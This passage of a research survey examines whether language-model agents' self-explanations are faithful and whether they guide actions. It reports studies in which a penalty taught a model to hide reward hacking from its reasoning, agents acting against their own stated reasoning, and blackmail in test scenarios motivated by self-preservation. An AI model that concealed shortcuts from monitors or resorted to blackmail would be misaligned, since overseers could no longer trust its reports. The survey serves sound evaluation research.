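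The second method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an addition that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't. This taught the models to disclose influences. The correlation between an addition's influence and its being mentioned reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with random words, and 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen with hints. The highest score on question types not used in training was 0.69. The models' explanations became shorter, and they didn't achieve these results by copying more of the question.

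These figures may be unreliable. For hints, the paper gives the same two scores (0.664 and 0.607) for both training methods, which may be a copying error. More importantly, Cheah and colleagues determined which additions mattered by testing the models before training, and training can change a model's decisions as well as its explanations. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from changes in the decisions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If they use the original's, a high score shows only that the trained model can describe the original model's decisions.

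The skill did not transfer well from one kind of influence to another. Llama, trained on random words, reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen did worse. So a developer who trains an agent to report when it followed a user's hint can't assume it will also report when it followed a habit.

### Training that teaches a model to keep quiet

A penalty can have the opposite effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that used a penalty meant to discourage *reward hacking*, getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon.

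In the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% *more* common. Anyone who read only the reasoning might mistakenly have thought that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

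These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all the model's answers. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

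The two studies used opposite incentives, and disclosure moved in the direction of the incentive each time. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a low rate of admitted shortcuts means a low rate of shortcuts, especially if she doesn't know how the developer trained the model. Google could detect the problem because it also looked at the solutions. Similarly, an evaluator of the compiler agent could check whether the "faster" program still does all of its calculations, whatever the agent says about the speed-up.

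### Reports that shift when the task has not changed

Agents also describe their own condition, for instance by saying they are stuck or confident. A user may take these statements as a sign of progress, although they are not reasons for a choice. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes.

He gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 the impossible task of submitting data to a program that rejected every submission and made up a new requirement each time. With every tool call, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its discomfort from 1 to 7. In one condition, it could also use a tool that supposedly cleared "accumulated state" and returned the model to a neutral baseline. The tool only sent back a reassuring message. In a control condition, the extra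 tool reported that the system was working.

The models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after they used the first tool. The fall ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, which had reported little discomfort, to 1.52 for Gemini. In one case, Opus went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. The neutral tool had much less effect, and none on Opus. None of the 200 runs in the study completed the task, so the models had no progress to report.

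Szeider then tested the tool's description separately from its message. The soothing description lowered the ratings by 1.29 points even with a neutral message. He also told the models that the language was cosmetic and that they should report only on the results of the task. This instruction failed to suppress the effect in two of the four models, so the abstract overstates the finding when it says without qualification that the instruction doesn't suppress it.

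The models chose when to use the tools, so if they tended to use the reset when their ratings were unusually high, some of the fall may have happened anyway. The comparison with the neutral tool makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. More basically, nobody knows what the ratings measure. If the soothing words changed something inside the model, a lower rating could be an accurate report of that change. Szeider accepts this and concludes only that the ratings are poor evidence of how the task is going.

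This is a sound reason to ignore a compiler agent's remark that it is "now confident" unless its measurements have also improved. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent chose interchange because of the miss rate. To test that more directly, an evaluator could adapt Szeider's method by describing the same setting in plain words on some runs and as a "cache rescue" on others. If the agent makes the same choice but cites cache misses only when it sees "cache rescue", the name is shaping the explanation. But the name might also have given the agent a new reason for the same choice, so the evaluator would have to change the miss rate under each name to find out.

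### Whether a model has access to its own decisions

Some critics think these tests check for something that can't exist. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model explaining an output is only running again to produce more text. A true explanation of the mechanism would draw on the model's training data, its parameters or the internal activity that produced the output. If the model can't draw on this information, its explanation can't reflect it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside what they explain, and recommends that chatbots warn users who ask for one.

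Herrewijnen and colleagues adopt this argument, and think it unlikely that a model's account of itself involves genuine introspection.

When a language model writes a later explanation, it usually has the original task and its own answer in its input. For each new word, it draws on internal results that it has computed for all of the earlier text, including results that led to the answer. Information about the decision could therefore reach the explanation. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, because the fact that the model is running again doesn't settle the question.

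Sarkar's argument also sets a higher standard than most users need. An agent's statement that "I chose this setting because of the high miss rate" can be true even if it doesn't mention the model's parameters. Sarkar notes that people rarely explain one another's behaviour by describing what happens in the brain.

Accuracy doesn't require special access either. A model might infer a plausible reason for its choice, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, and be right. The observer test can't distinguish a correct inference from introspection unless it includes an outsider's explanations.

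In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, researchers replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes were less helpful than the model's own explanations in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain. The difference was 1.7 points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.6) for Gemma 3, whose models don't write a chain of thought before they answer. Gemma 3's advantage therefore can't come from a chain of thought that the other model never saw, though this might contribute to the advantage in other families.

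This advantage suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. But the outsider's explanations were still about nine-tenths as useful as the model's own. For Qwen 3, the normalized gain was 34.2% with its own explanations and 31.2% with the outsider's. Most of the information the observers gained was therefore available to any capable model given the question and the answer.

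Even the remaining tenth may not be introspection in the ordinary sense, because the model may be explaining the decision with the same habits it used to make it, without consulting any record of the decision. Suppose a model always gives great weight to blood pressure. When it guesses why someone might have made a diagnosis, it will name blood pressure first, and its guess will fit its own decisions better than another model's guess would. Similarly, a person who guesses why her friend chose a film may describe her own taste.

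A stricter comparison would let the outsider learn those habits. *Looking inward* (Binder et al., 2025), whose approach the researchers followed, claims that language models can introspect, meaning they can acquire knowledge from their internal states and not from their training data. To test this for the compiler agent, an evaluator could train a second model on thousands of the agent's past choices and have both models predict the agent's next choices. If the agent still predicted itself better, shared habits would be a less convincing explanation.

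The training experiment by Cheah and colleagues provides only limited support for introspection because it lacks such a comparison. Their models learned to detect which additions had changed their answers, but an outsider with the same training might have learned this too, perhaps by noticing that hints matter most when a question is hard. The skill also did not transfer to the other kind of addition, although one might have expected it to if the models had learned to consult their own processing. However, the failures before training don't prove that the models lacked the information, since a model may have information that it has not learned to report.

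The strongest sceptical claim, that a model's account of its decision can't contain any privileged information, therefore looks doubtful. The evidence fits a weaker claim well, that models mostly explain themselves by giving a reason that would make sense, and are often right because sensible reasons often do influence them. Such explanations are likely to fail where the true cause is embarrassing, odd or unlike anything a person would cite.

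### Whether the tests suit language models

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that the usual tests were designed for simpler systems and rest on assumptions that fail for language models. This objection applies whether or not models have access to their own decisions.

A model's answers can vary randomly, so tests need repeated runs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a check of this sort for two models, calculating how well an observer would predict a model's answers if she always knew the most likely one. For Qwen3-32B, her normalized gain would be 77.8%, while real observers achieved 35.6% with the model's explanations. For a Gemma model, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains some, but not most, of the observers' errors.

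Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model can react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. This is a serious problem for tests that insert random words, because an inserted word may make the sentence slightly odd as well as change its meaning. The evaluator can estimate the size of this effect by making harmless changes too. Suppose the agent changes its choice in 8 of 100 tasks when she rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, and in 30 of 100 when she lowers the miss rate. The miss rate probably accounts for only about 22 of those 30 changes. She can't tell which 22, so she should judge the agent's explanations by the overall pattern rather than by a single case.

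Their third complaint is that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may still classify a review as positive after someone removes every word that expresses an opinion. But this is more a finding about the model than a flaw in the test, and Herrewijnen and colleagues say that such a result can show that an explanation is unfaithful. If the compiler agent says it based its choice on the miss rate, but makes the same choice without being given one, we have good reason to suspect that it was acting from habit, unless a backup reason took over.

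Artificial inputs can also cause errors, because a model may notice that they are strange and respond to the strangeness. Drawing the second case from real records, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does, greatly reduces this risk. For the compiler agent, the evaluator could use pairs of real programs that differ in only one or two respects. She would have less control over how the programs differ, but the agent would have no reason to treat either one as a test.

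Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude prediction by an observer from their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. Their objections therefore apply mainly to the input-change test, while the more favourable evidence comes from observer prediction. They want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make good decisions. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their own proposal needs a test of faithfulness, even an imperfect one.

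## Testing whether the explanation guides the action

An explanation can help an observer predict an agent's choices without influencing them. To test whether it influences them, an evaluator needs to get the explanation before the agent acts and see what the agent does when the explanation is different. Comparing what an agent writes with what it does is easier and a reasonable place to start.

### Agents that do not do what they say

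Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had the model Gemma2 27B play a game in which each of several buttons pays a different average reward, unknown to the player. They told the model to apply a standard method called UCB. The method scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger the less often the player has tried the button, and the player presses the button with the highest score. The model's written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. But even when the calculation was correct, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for this last figure.)

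Gemma2 27B is old and fairly small, so current agents may do much better. Its reasoning did change what it did, but usually not enough to make it follow its own calculation. In games with ten buttons, it tried about 65% of the buttons when it reasoned before each press and about 25% when it did not.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares models' stated values with their advice. For each of several thousand personal dilemmas, a model rated whether to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally each of ten broad values, such as security and tradition. It then advised the person, either at once or after four steps of written reasoning, and a judge model identified the values in the advice. The table shows how closely the ratings and advice agreed on 500 dilemmas. Perfect agreement scores 1, and random ratings score about 0.3.

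| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Agreement was low throughout, and reasoning lowered it further for every model except Gemini. Some of the disagreement may come from the measure, because advice can respect a value without mentioning it. For example, someone who cares about tradition wouldn't necessarily mention it when helping a friend choose a laptop.

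Another result from Rakshit and colleagues bears more directly on guidance. When they corrected the values in GPT-4o's reasoning and had it write new advice from the corrected version, agreement rose only from 0.432 to 0.444. Rewriting the advice itself raised agreement from 0.451 to 0.577, which is unsurprising because the rewriting targeted what the judge measured. The small gain from correcting the reasoning suggests that the advice depended only weakly on it, unless the corrections were slight. There was still some dependence, since people who compared the two versions without knowing which was which preferred the corrected one in 57–60% of the cases where they had a preference.

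*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures the mismatch without relying on what the agent writes. The agent, a model called gpt-oss-20b, moves around a small map where it has to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and the value it places on each situation from its choices. They define the *belief-action gap*, R, as the value the agent gives up by not taking the action that its estimated beliefs favor:

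R = max<sub>a′</sub> E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here a is the action taken, T(s, a) is the situation that results from taking it in situation s, and g is the estimated value of that result. E averages over the situations the agent might be in, weighted by how likely it seems to think each one is. In one example from the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, although moving up has an expected value of 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. The agent could expect 5.34 if it knew exactly where it was, but the formula leaves out this further loss because it comes from uncertainty rather than from acting against a belief.

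Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to act without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In situations the belief estimator had not seen in training, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199. The estimator identified the agent's exact location less often after reasoning (13% of the time, down from 35%), so a clearer picture of the map doesn't explain the improvement.

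The researchers estimated g separately for the two conditions. Their estimates predicted only 29% of the agent's moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a poor model of what the agent values.

Even a perfect match between an agent's explanations and its actions would prove little about whether the explanations guide the actions. The agent may have chosen an action first and then written a reason to fit it, or the same measurements may have produced both. A mismatch is more informative. If an agent writes that one button is best and presses another, something other than its written conclusion determined its choice, so correcting the explanation may not correct the action.

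### Changing the explanation and resampling the action

A direct test changes the explanation and nothing else:

1. Run the agent until it has written its reason but has not yet named an action, and save everything it has seen and written.
2. Make two copies. In one, change the reason. In the other, make a neutral edit of about the same size, such as a rewording.
3. Have the agent continue many times from each copy, with the same task, measurements and list of actions.
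4. Subtract the share of runs with the original action after the changed reason from the share after the neutral edit.

For the compiler agent, the evaluator might replace the claim that most reads miss the cache with one that the program spends most of its time waiting for the disk. Suppose the agent turns on loop interchange in 17 of 20 runs after the neutral edit and in 6 of 20 after the edit that changes the reason. The effect is 85% − 30% = 55 percentage points.

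The neutral edit is necessary because models can react to trivial changes of wording, as they can in tests that change the input. With only 20 runs of each kind, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 75 points. Further runs are better spread over many programs than repeated on this one, since the agent may treat one program unusually.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to let the agent keep writing after the edit. If she makes it choose an action immediately, she measures how it acts on the edited text. Letting it continue is closer to normal use, but the agent may then notice that the measurements contradict the new diagnosis and correct it. Comparing results from the two versions shows how often the agent catches a bad diagnosis before acting on it. Most of the experiments below force an immediate choice.

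### Following the conclusion or following the reason

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* combined the agent's map and instructions from one decision with the beginning of its reasoning from another, where it had made a different move, and then forced it to choose. Across 396 such pairs, the agent gave an average probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13–0.17 to the move it had originally made with that map and those instructions. The result was similar whether the paper used the first tenth, half or nine-tenths of the borrowed reasoning. Telling the agent to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

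Borrowed reasoning replaces all of the agent's own reasoning at once, so they also tried inserting a single sentence stating that, on another look at the grid, the correct move was the agent's current second choice. The table shows how often the agent switched to that move, grouped by how strongly it already favored the move it would otherwise have made.

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Switched to the inserted move |
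|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. Subtracting this leaves an effect of about 53 percentage points even where the agent was almost certain.

The inserted sentence, which the paper calls counter-evidence, only states a conclusion. It gives no evidence for it and doesn't mention a wall, the key or the door. The agent usually adopted the conclusion anyway, so the experiment shows that the text can redirect the action, but not that the agent weighs the reasons in the text.

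Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, come closer to separating the effect of an agent's reasoning from the effect of the facts it reasons about. Their agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive and never touch a locked one. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the agent reason about each history, and then swapped the reasoning within each pair. When the file was locked and the models kept their original reasoning, the two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, never moved it. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, they moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and 41 of 104 pairs respectively, about as often as when it really was unlocked. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the actual lock changed whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

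The researchers then edited the agent's reasoning, changing only the explicit statements about the lock from "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. Only one pair showed a change in whether the agent moved the file. One edited text listed alpha.log as "unlocked (don't touch)" but still concluded that a different file was the only unlocked one, and the agent left alpha.log where it was.

When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether the file was locked, its answer shifted strongly towards the edited value. The edit also made the command to move a locked file more likely, but rarely by enough to change the model's choice. On a logarithmic scale, this increase was about a quarter of that from the full swap. Some of the original reason remained because the edit missed phrases such as "it's unlocked".

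An agent can follow its explanation in two ways. It follows the stated *conclusion* if it takes the action named in the text, and the stated *reason* if its action depends on the facts given in support. Suppose a cook's note reads, "The oven runs cold, so the bread needs ten extra minutes." Someone changes "cold" to "hot" but leaves the rest. A cook who follows the conclusion still bakes the bread for longer, while one who follows the reason questions the extra time.

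*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) provides further evidence of conclusion-following in arithmetic problems. Models received a correct solution whose final line stated a wrong answer. The main model tested gave the wrong answer in 63% of trials, although it could often compute the right one from the steps. Phi-3-mini, a small model from another family, gave the wrong answer in 47%.

Giving an agent the relevant facts can have surprisingly little effect if it doesn't also work out what to do about them. Mouseli and Moayedi gave their agents an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the choice. On the same set of saved situations, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file without any reasoning, in 32% with the table, and in 6% with its own reasoning, in which it also worked out what to do. With the table, it often moved a file that was listed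 as locked.

The evaluator can vary the compiler agent's reason and conclusion separately. In this table, "larger reads" means reading the input file in bigger pieces, which is a sensible way to deal with a slow disk.

| Reason in the text | Conclusion in the text | Agent that follows conclusions | Agent that follows reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache misses | Turn on interchange | Interchange | Interchange |
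| Cache misses | Use larger reads | Larger reads | Interchange |
| Slow disk | Turn on interchange | Interchange | Larger reads |
| Slow disk | None yet | Whatever it then concludes | Larger reads |

The last row is the most useful in practice. A user who corrects an agent's diagnosis normally lets it make a new plan, so she needs to know whether the diagnosis shapes the plan. Editing a finished text can't show this. Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge that their edit tests how the action uses the finished reasoning, not how the model reaches its plan. The evaluator should therefore change the reason, delete everything after it and let the agent continue from there. If the new plan fits the new reason and the agent carries it out, the reason has guided the action through the conclusion. An agent that follows conclusions at the last step can still pass this test.

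*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a board game. The researchers removed paragraphs from a model's reasoning, reran the model on what remained, and concluded that the reasoning drives the choice of move. They labelled paragraphs that analysed a candidate move separately from those that confirmed the final choice. Evaluators of other agents should also label the two separately, because removing an analysis tests something different from removing a conclusion.

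### Decisions settled before the text ends

An agent may have already decided what to do when it writes the text that precedes its action. To find out when an agent decides, researchers interrupt its reasoning at many points and force a choice each time. The *commitment point* is the point after which the agent's preferred action no longer changes.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the median commitment point over 1,276 decisions was 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before that point, the agent changed its preferred move six times on average. The text announced the choice in 753 of these decisions, and in all but one of them the preference had already settled, typically about 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier. Someone who reads the reasoning as it appears will therefore often see the agent weighing options after it has settled on a move.

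In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) gave models questions in mathematics, logic and science. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence to find the one that raised the model's confidence most. In gpt-oss-20b, this sentence typically raised confidence 4.6 times as much as the next most important one, so the answer emerged quite suddenly. The position of the jump depended mainly on the model. A Gemma 4 model reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The models often questioned and rechecked the answer afterward, with little effect on it. The researchers excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the useful share of its reasoning may be smaller across questions in general.

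Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Theater* that question difficulty also matters. They trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity and had another language model, the monitor, look for the answer in the text. On fairly easy questions that mostly require recall, the probe was accurate near the start of the reasoning, while the monitor became accurate only much later. On hard science questions, the two improved more nearly together. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improve, with zero meaning that they improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For a larger gpt-oss model, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

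Some of the visible hesitation was genuine. Passages in which a model backtracked or expressed a sudden insight appeared almost only in responses where the probe also recorded a large shift.

An agent can choose an action even earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that before a model had written any reasoning, researchers could detect with high confidence whether it would call a tool. If the agent then explains why it needs the tool, that explanation may have played no part in the choice, even though it comes before the call.

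An early preference can still change. When the map-reading agent gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, it still had an 8.9% chance of changing its preference later. Altering the text after the commitment point can also change the outcome. Scalena and colleagues randomly changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the jump in confidence and 95% if they came after it. With half of the numbers changed, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. They call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the decision without affecting it. That fits the text the model actually wrote, but changing half of the numbers in the later text changed more than a quarter of the answers.

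The edit-and-resample test is also limited because it measures whether a different explanation would change the action, not whether the original explanation made any difference. To check that, the evaluator can also make the agent choose before it writes its explanation. These invented counts give the number of runs, out of 20, in which each of two agents turns on loop interchange.

| Text before the choice | Agent that decides early | Agent that decides late |
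|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16 | 5 |
| Explanation with a neutral edit | 17 | 17 |
| Explanation with the reason changed | 6 | 6 |

The effect is 55 points for both agents, and a user could steer either one by correcting its explanation. But the early decider would usually have turned on interchange even without its explanation, whereas the late decider's explanation raised the number of runs in which it did so from 5 to 17. Only the late decider's result is good evidence that the agent's own explanation caused its usual choice.

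The comparison with no explanation also has a weakness, because writing any text lets a model do more computation. To control for this, Mouseli and Moayedi replaced the agent's reasoning with an equal number of dots. Qwen3-8B then broke the rule in 47% of its attempts, almost as often as with no reasoning, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning.

### Changing the model's internal activity

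A decision can also depend on information inside the model that never appears in the text. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) set up conflicts between two answers. For example, they tell a model that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. They count an answer as a belief to the extent that they can decode it from the model's internal activity while it reasons. This definition is functional and doesn't require the model to hold the answer to be true.

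The researchers then strengthened the model's internal representation of the answer it had not chosen. This shifted the balance between the answers in the intended direction in 66.7–85.4% of cases, depending on the model, task and answer, compared with 50% expected by chance. Random noise and unrelated representations had no similar effect. The edit could reverse the final answer even when the researchers kept the written reasoning fixed, so the representation could affect the answer without changing the text. An evaluator who changes only the text may therefore miss part of what causes a choice.

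The internal edits in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* had much weaker effects. The researchers could estimate how decided the agent was from its internal activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning. But when they pushed this activity in a direction associated with a particular move, the agent switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as for a random push of equal size. Replacing all the activity at those tokens with activity from another decision redirected 20.8% of choices.

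These results conflict less than they seem to. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues repeated their edit throughout the reasoning instead of making it at the end, and they count any shift in the right direction as a success, even if the answer stays the same. The weaker result is based only on actual changes of move. Some decisions may also be easier to control by changing a model's internal activity. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a single direction in Qwen3-8B's internal activity and reports that it is sufficient and necessary for the decision to call a tool.

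A failed internal edit doesn't show that the information is unused, because the researchers may have edited the wrong place. The researchers behind the map experiment acknowledge this, and they couldn't check their method against an edit known to work. Most evaluators also lack access to the model's workings, so they can only change the text.

### Unnatural text, backup causes and instructions

A model may react to the odd wording of an edited explanation rather than to its content. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that inserting text from outside the model had smaller and less stable effects on its decisions than text the model had produced itself. They recommend having the model continue from the same point many times and selecting a continuation with the desired property. The evaluator could have the compiler agent write its diagnosis a hundred times and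 keep the versions that name the disk as the cause. The agent would have written these versions itself, but it may rarely name the disk when the measurements indicate the cache. The selected versions may also differ from the others in ways besides the named cause, so she should compare them with diagnoses from the same batch that name the cache.

Resampling can also test whether an alarming explanation influenced the action. In test scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had little influence on whether the model did so, although a reader would naturally take such sentences as the motive. They also point out that a model may repeat a deleted step later in its reasoning. An evaluator who deletes the cache diagnosis should therefore check whether the agent writes it again before acting. Otherwise, she may wrongly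 conclude that the diagnosis didn't matter.

Changing the explanation may not change the action if another cause is enough to produce it. For example, if the table of measurements still shows a high miss rate, the agent may choose loop interchange whatever diagnosis the evaluator inserts. The result can also depend on the kind of edit. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), replacing a model's reasoning with dots changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, but inserting reasoning that supported the opposite answer often changed them. The first test alone would have suggested that the reasoning hardly mattered. The paper interprets these results as evidence that the model forms an answer early but changes it when given a contrary argument.

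The evaluator should therefore try both deleting and contradicting the stated reason, and repeat the test with the most likely rival causes removed. One easily overlooked rival is the agent's earlier notes, which often stay in its prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B in 75 situations where a note correctly recorded a file as unlocked and a later event locked it. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its notes in the prompt and in 10 with the notes removed. With fresh reasoning and the notes still there, it moved the file in 21. An explanation can keep guiding an agent after it has become false, so the evaluator has to change the reason in earlier notes as well as in the latest text.

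Finally, developers train language models to follow instructions, so an agent may obey a sentence such as "the correct move is up" instead of reasoning from it. To reduce this risk, the changed reason should not name an action. The evaluator can also put the changed diagnosis in a user message and leave out the agent's own explanation. If the effect is the same, the agent's explanation has no more influence than other text in the prompt.

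Making changes that should push the agent in opposite directions also helps. The evaluator changes the diagnosis to a slow disk on programs where the agent blames cache misses, and to cache misses on programs where it blames the disk. An agent that is only disrupted by the edits will choose its original action less often in both cases. An agent that follows its reasons will turn interchange on less often in the first case and more often in the second.

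## Putting the three results together

Each test produces a rate, such as the share of explanations that are coherent. The rates don't show how often a single explanation passes all three tests. To find that out, the evaluator has to run all three tests on the same episodes and count how often each combination of passes and failures occurs. An episode is one task, from the agent's first measurement to the final result.

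### Counting the combinations

The evaluator can run every test from one saved copy of an episode. She pauses the agent after it has written its explanation and before it acts, and sends the explanation to the coherence judge. To test guidance, she reruns the agent from this point with the reason changed. She then lets the original run finish, records whether the program became faster, and runs the experiments needed to test the agent's causal claims.

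She leaves the claim that the program will become faster to a separate column for success. An explanation is fully accurate only if all its other claims about the program are true and each reason really supports what the agent infers from it. By this standard, an incoherent explanation can't be fully accurate. (The eight-case table used a looser standard, which allowed it.)

The table gives invented results for 200 episodes.

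| Coherent | Accurate | Guiding | Episodes | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 60 | 51 |
| yes | yes | no | 40 | 26 |
| yes | no | yes | 50 | 20 |
| yes | no | no | 30 | 21 |
| no | no | yes | 5 | 2 |
| no | no | no | 15 | 10 |
| | | **Total** | 200 | 130 |

Of the 200 explanations, 90% are coherent, 50% are accurate and 57.5% guide the action, but only 30% meet all three conditions. That last figure can't be calculated from the separate rates. Every accurate explanation is coherent, so the 30% depends on how many of the 100 accurate explanations are also among the 115 that guide the action. That number must be at least 15 (7.5%), because 100 and 115 add up to 15 more than the 200 episodes, and it could be as high as 100 (50%).

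At the lower limit, the agent would act on all 100 of its inaccurate explanations and only 15 of its 100 accurate ones. At the upper limit, it would act on all the accurate explanations and only 15 of the inaccurate ones. The separate rates would be the same in both cases. Chacón Sartori's totals allow a similar range. In the invented counts, the agent acts on 60 of its 100 accurate explanations and 55 of its 100 inaccurate ones, so accuracy makes little difference to whether it acts on an explanation.

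The success column shows that the agent succeeded less often when it acted on a coherent but false explanation (20 of 50 episodes) than when it wrote one and ignored it (21 of 30). Unless the programs in the first group were harder, better diagnoses would help most there.

An evaluator who tested only the successful episodes would find that 51 of 130 (39%) met all three conditions, instead of 30%. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses this problem for faithfulness scores calculated only from correct answers. It derives conditions under which the selection would reverse the ranking of two models, but its experiments did not test that prediction. It recommends scoring every response where possible, and otherwise stating which ones the score covers.

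The joint counts are also uncertain. With 200 episodes, the true rate behind the 30% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 37%, and the row with only five episodes can't support any conclusion. Errors in the tests add to this uncertainty. If each test gives the right verdict 90% of the time and the errors are unrelated, all three verdicts are right in only 73% of episodes.

Whether an explanation is accurate about what caused the agent's decision needs to be reported separately. The tests for this compare the agent's choices across many tasks and rarely show whether its explanation of a single decision is accurate.

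### A published joint classification

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, sorted the behaviour of 18 models on 1,076 tasks in a similar way. To measure "knowing", they showed a model a task and a list of tools and asked it to mark each tool as needed or not, without doing the task. To measure "acting", they had it do the task in a separate run and recorded which tools it used. They compared the tools it marked as needed and the tools it used with those the task required.

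This gives four categories. In *consistent competence*, the model judged and acted correctly, and in a *cognitive issue*, it judged and acted wrongly. In an *alignment issue*, it judged correctly but acted wrongly, and in *behavioral competence*, it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The *directional gap* is the share of alignment issues minus the share of behavioral competence. The table shows the results for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons before it responds.

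| Tasks | Version | Both right | Only judgement right | Only action right | Both wrong | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All need tools | Without reasoning | 53.2% | 43.9% | 1.3% | 1.6% | +42.58 |
| All need tools | With reasoning | 92.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% | +1.96 |
| None need tools | Without reasoning | 6.3% | 1.8% | 38.9% | 53.0% | −37.18 |
| None need tools | With reasoning | 4.8% | 19.9% | 13.6% | 61.8% | +6.28 |

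The gap fell from +42.58 to +1.96 points where every task needed tools. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly turns judgements that were already correct into the matching tool calls. They may be right, but the developers trained the two versions differently, so reasoning isn't the only difference between them.

The gap is also a poor summary of the table. It is the difference between two rates, in the first row 97.10% correct judgements minus 54.52% correct actions, so it doesn't show how often both were right. Where no task needed tools, the gap moved much closer to zero with reasoning, but the share of tasks with both right fell. The four counts are far more useful because they include this share. On the same tasks, the model o4-mini judged correctly 60% of the time and acted correctly 54% of the time. Those rates would allow it to get both right on anywhere from 14% to 54% of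 tasks, and the joint count gives 36%.

Li and colleagues rightly report task success as a separate measure. Qwen3-Max solved 96% of the tasks that needed no tools, but it both judged and acted correctly in only 6% of them. It usually used tools it didn't need and still got the right answer.

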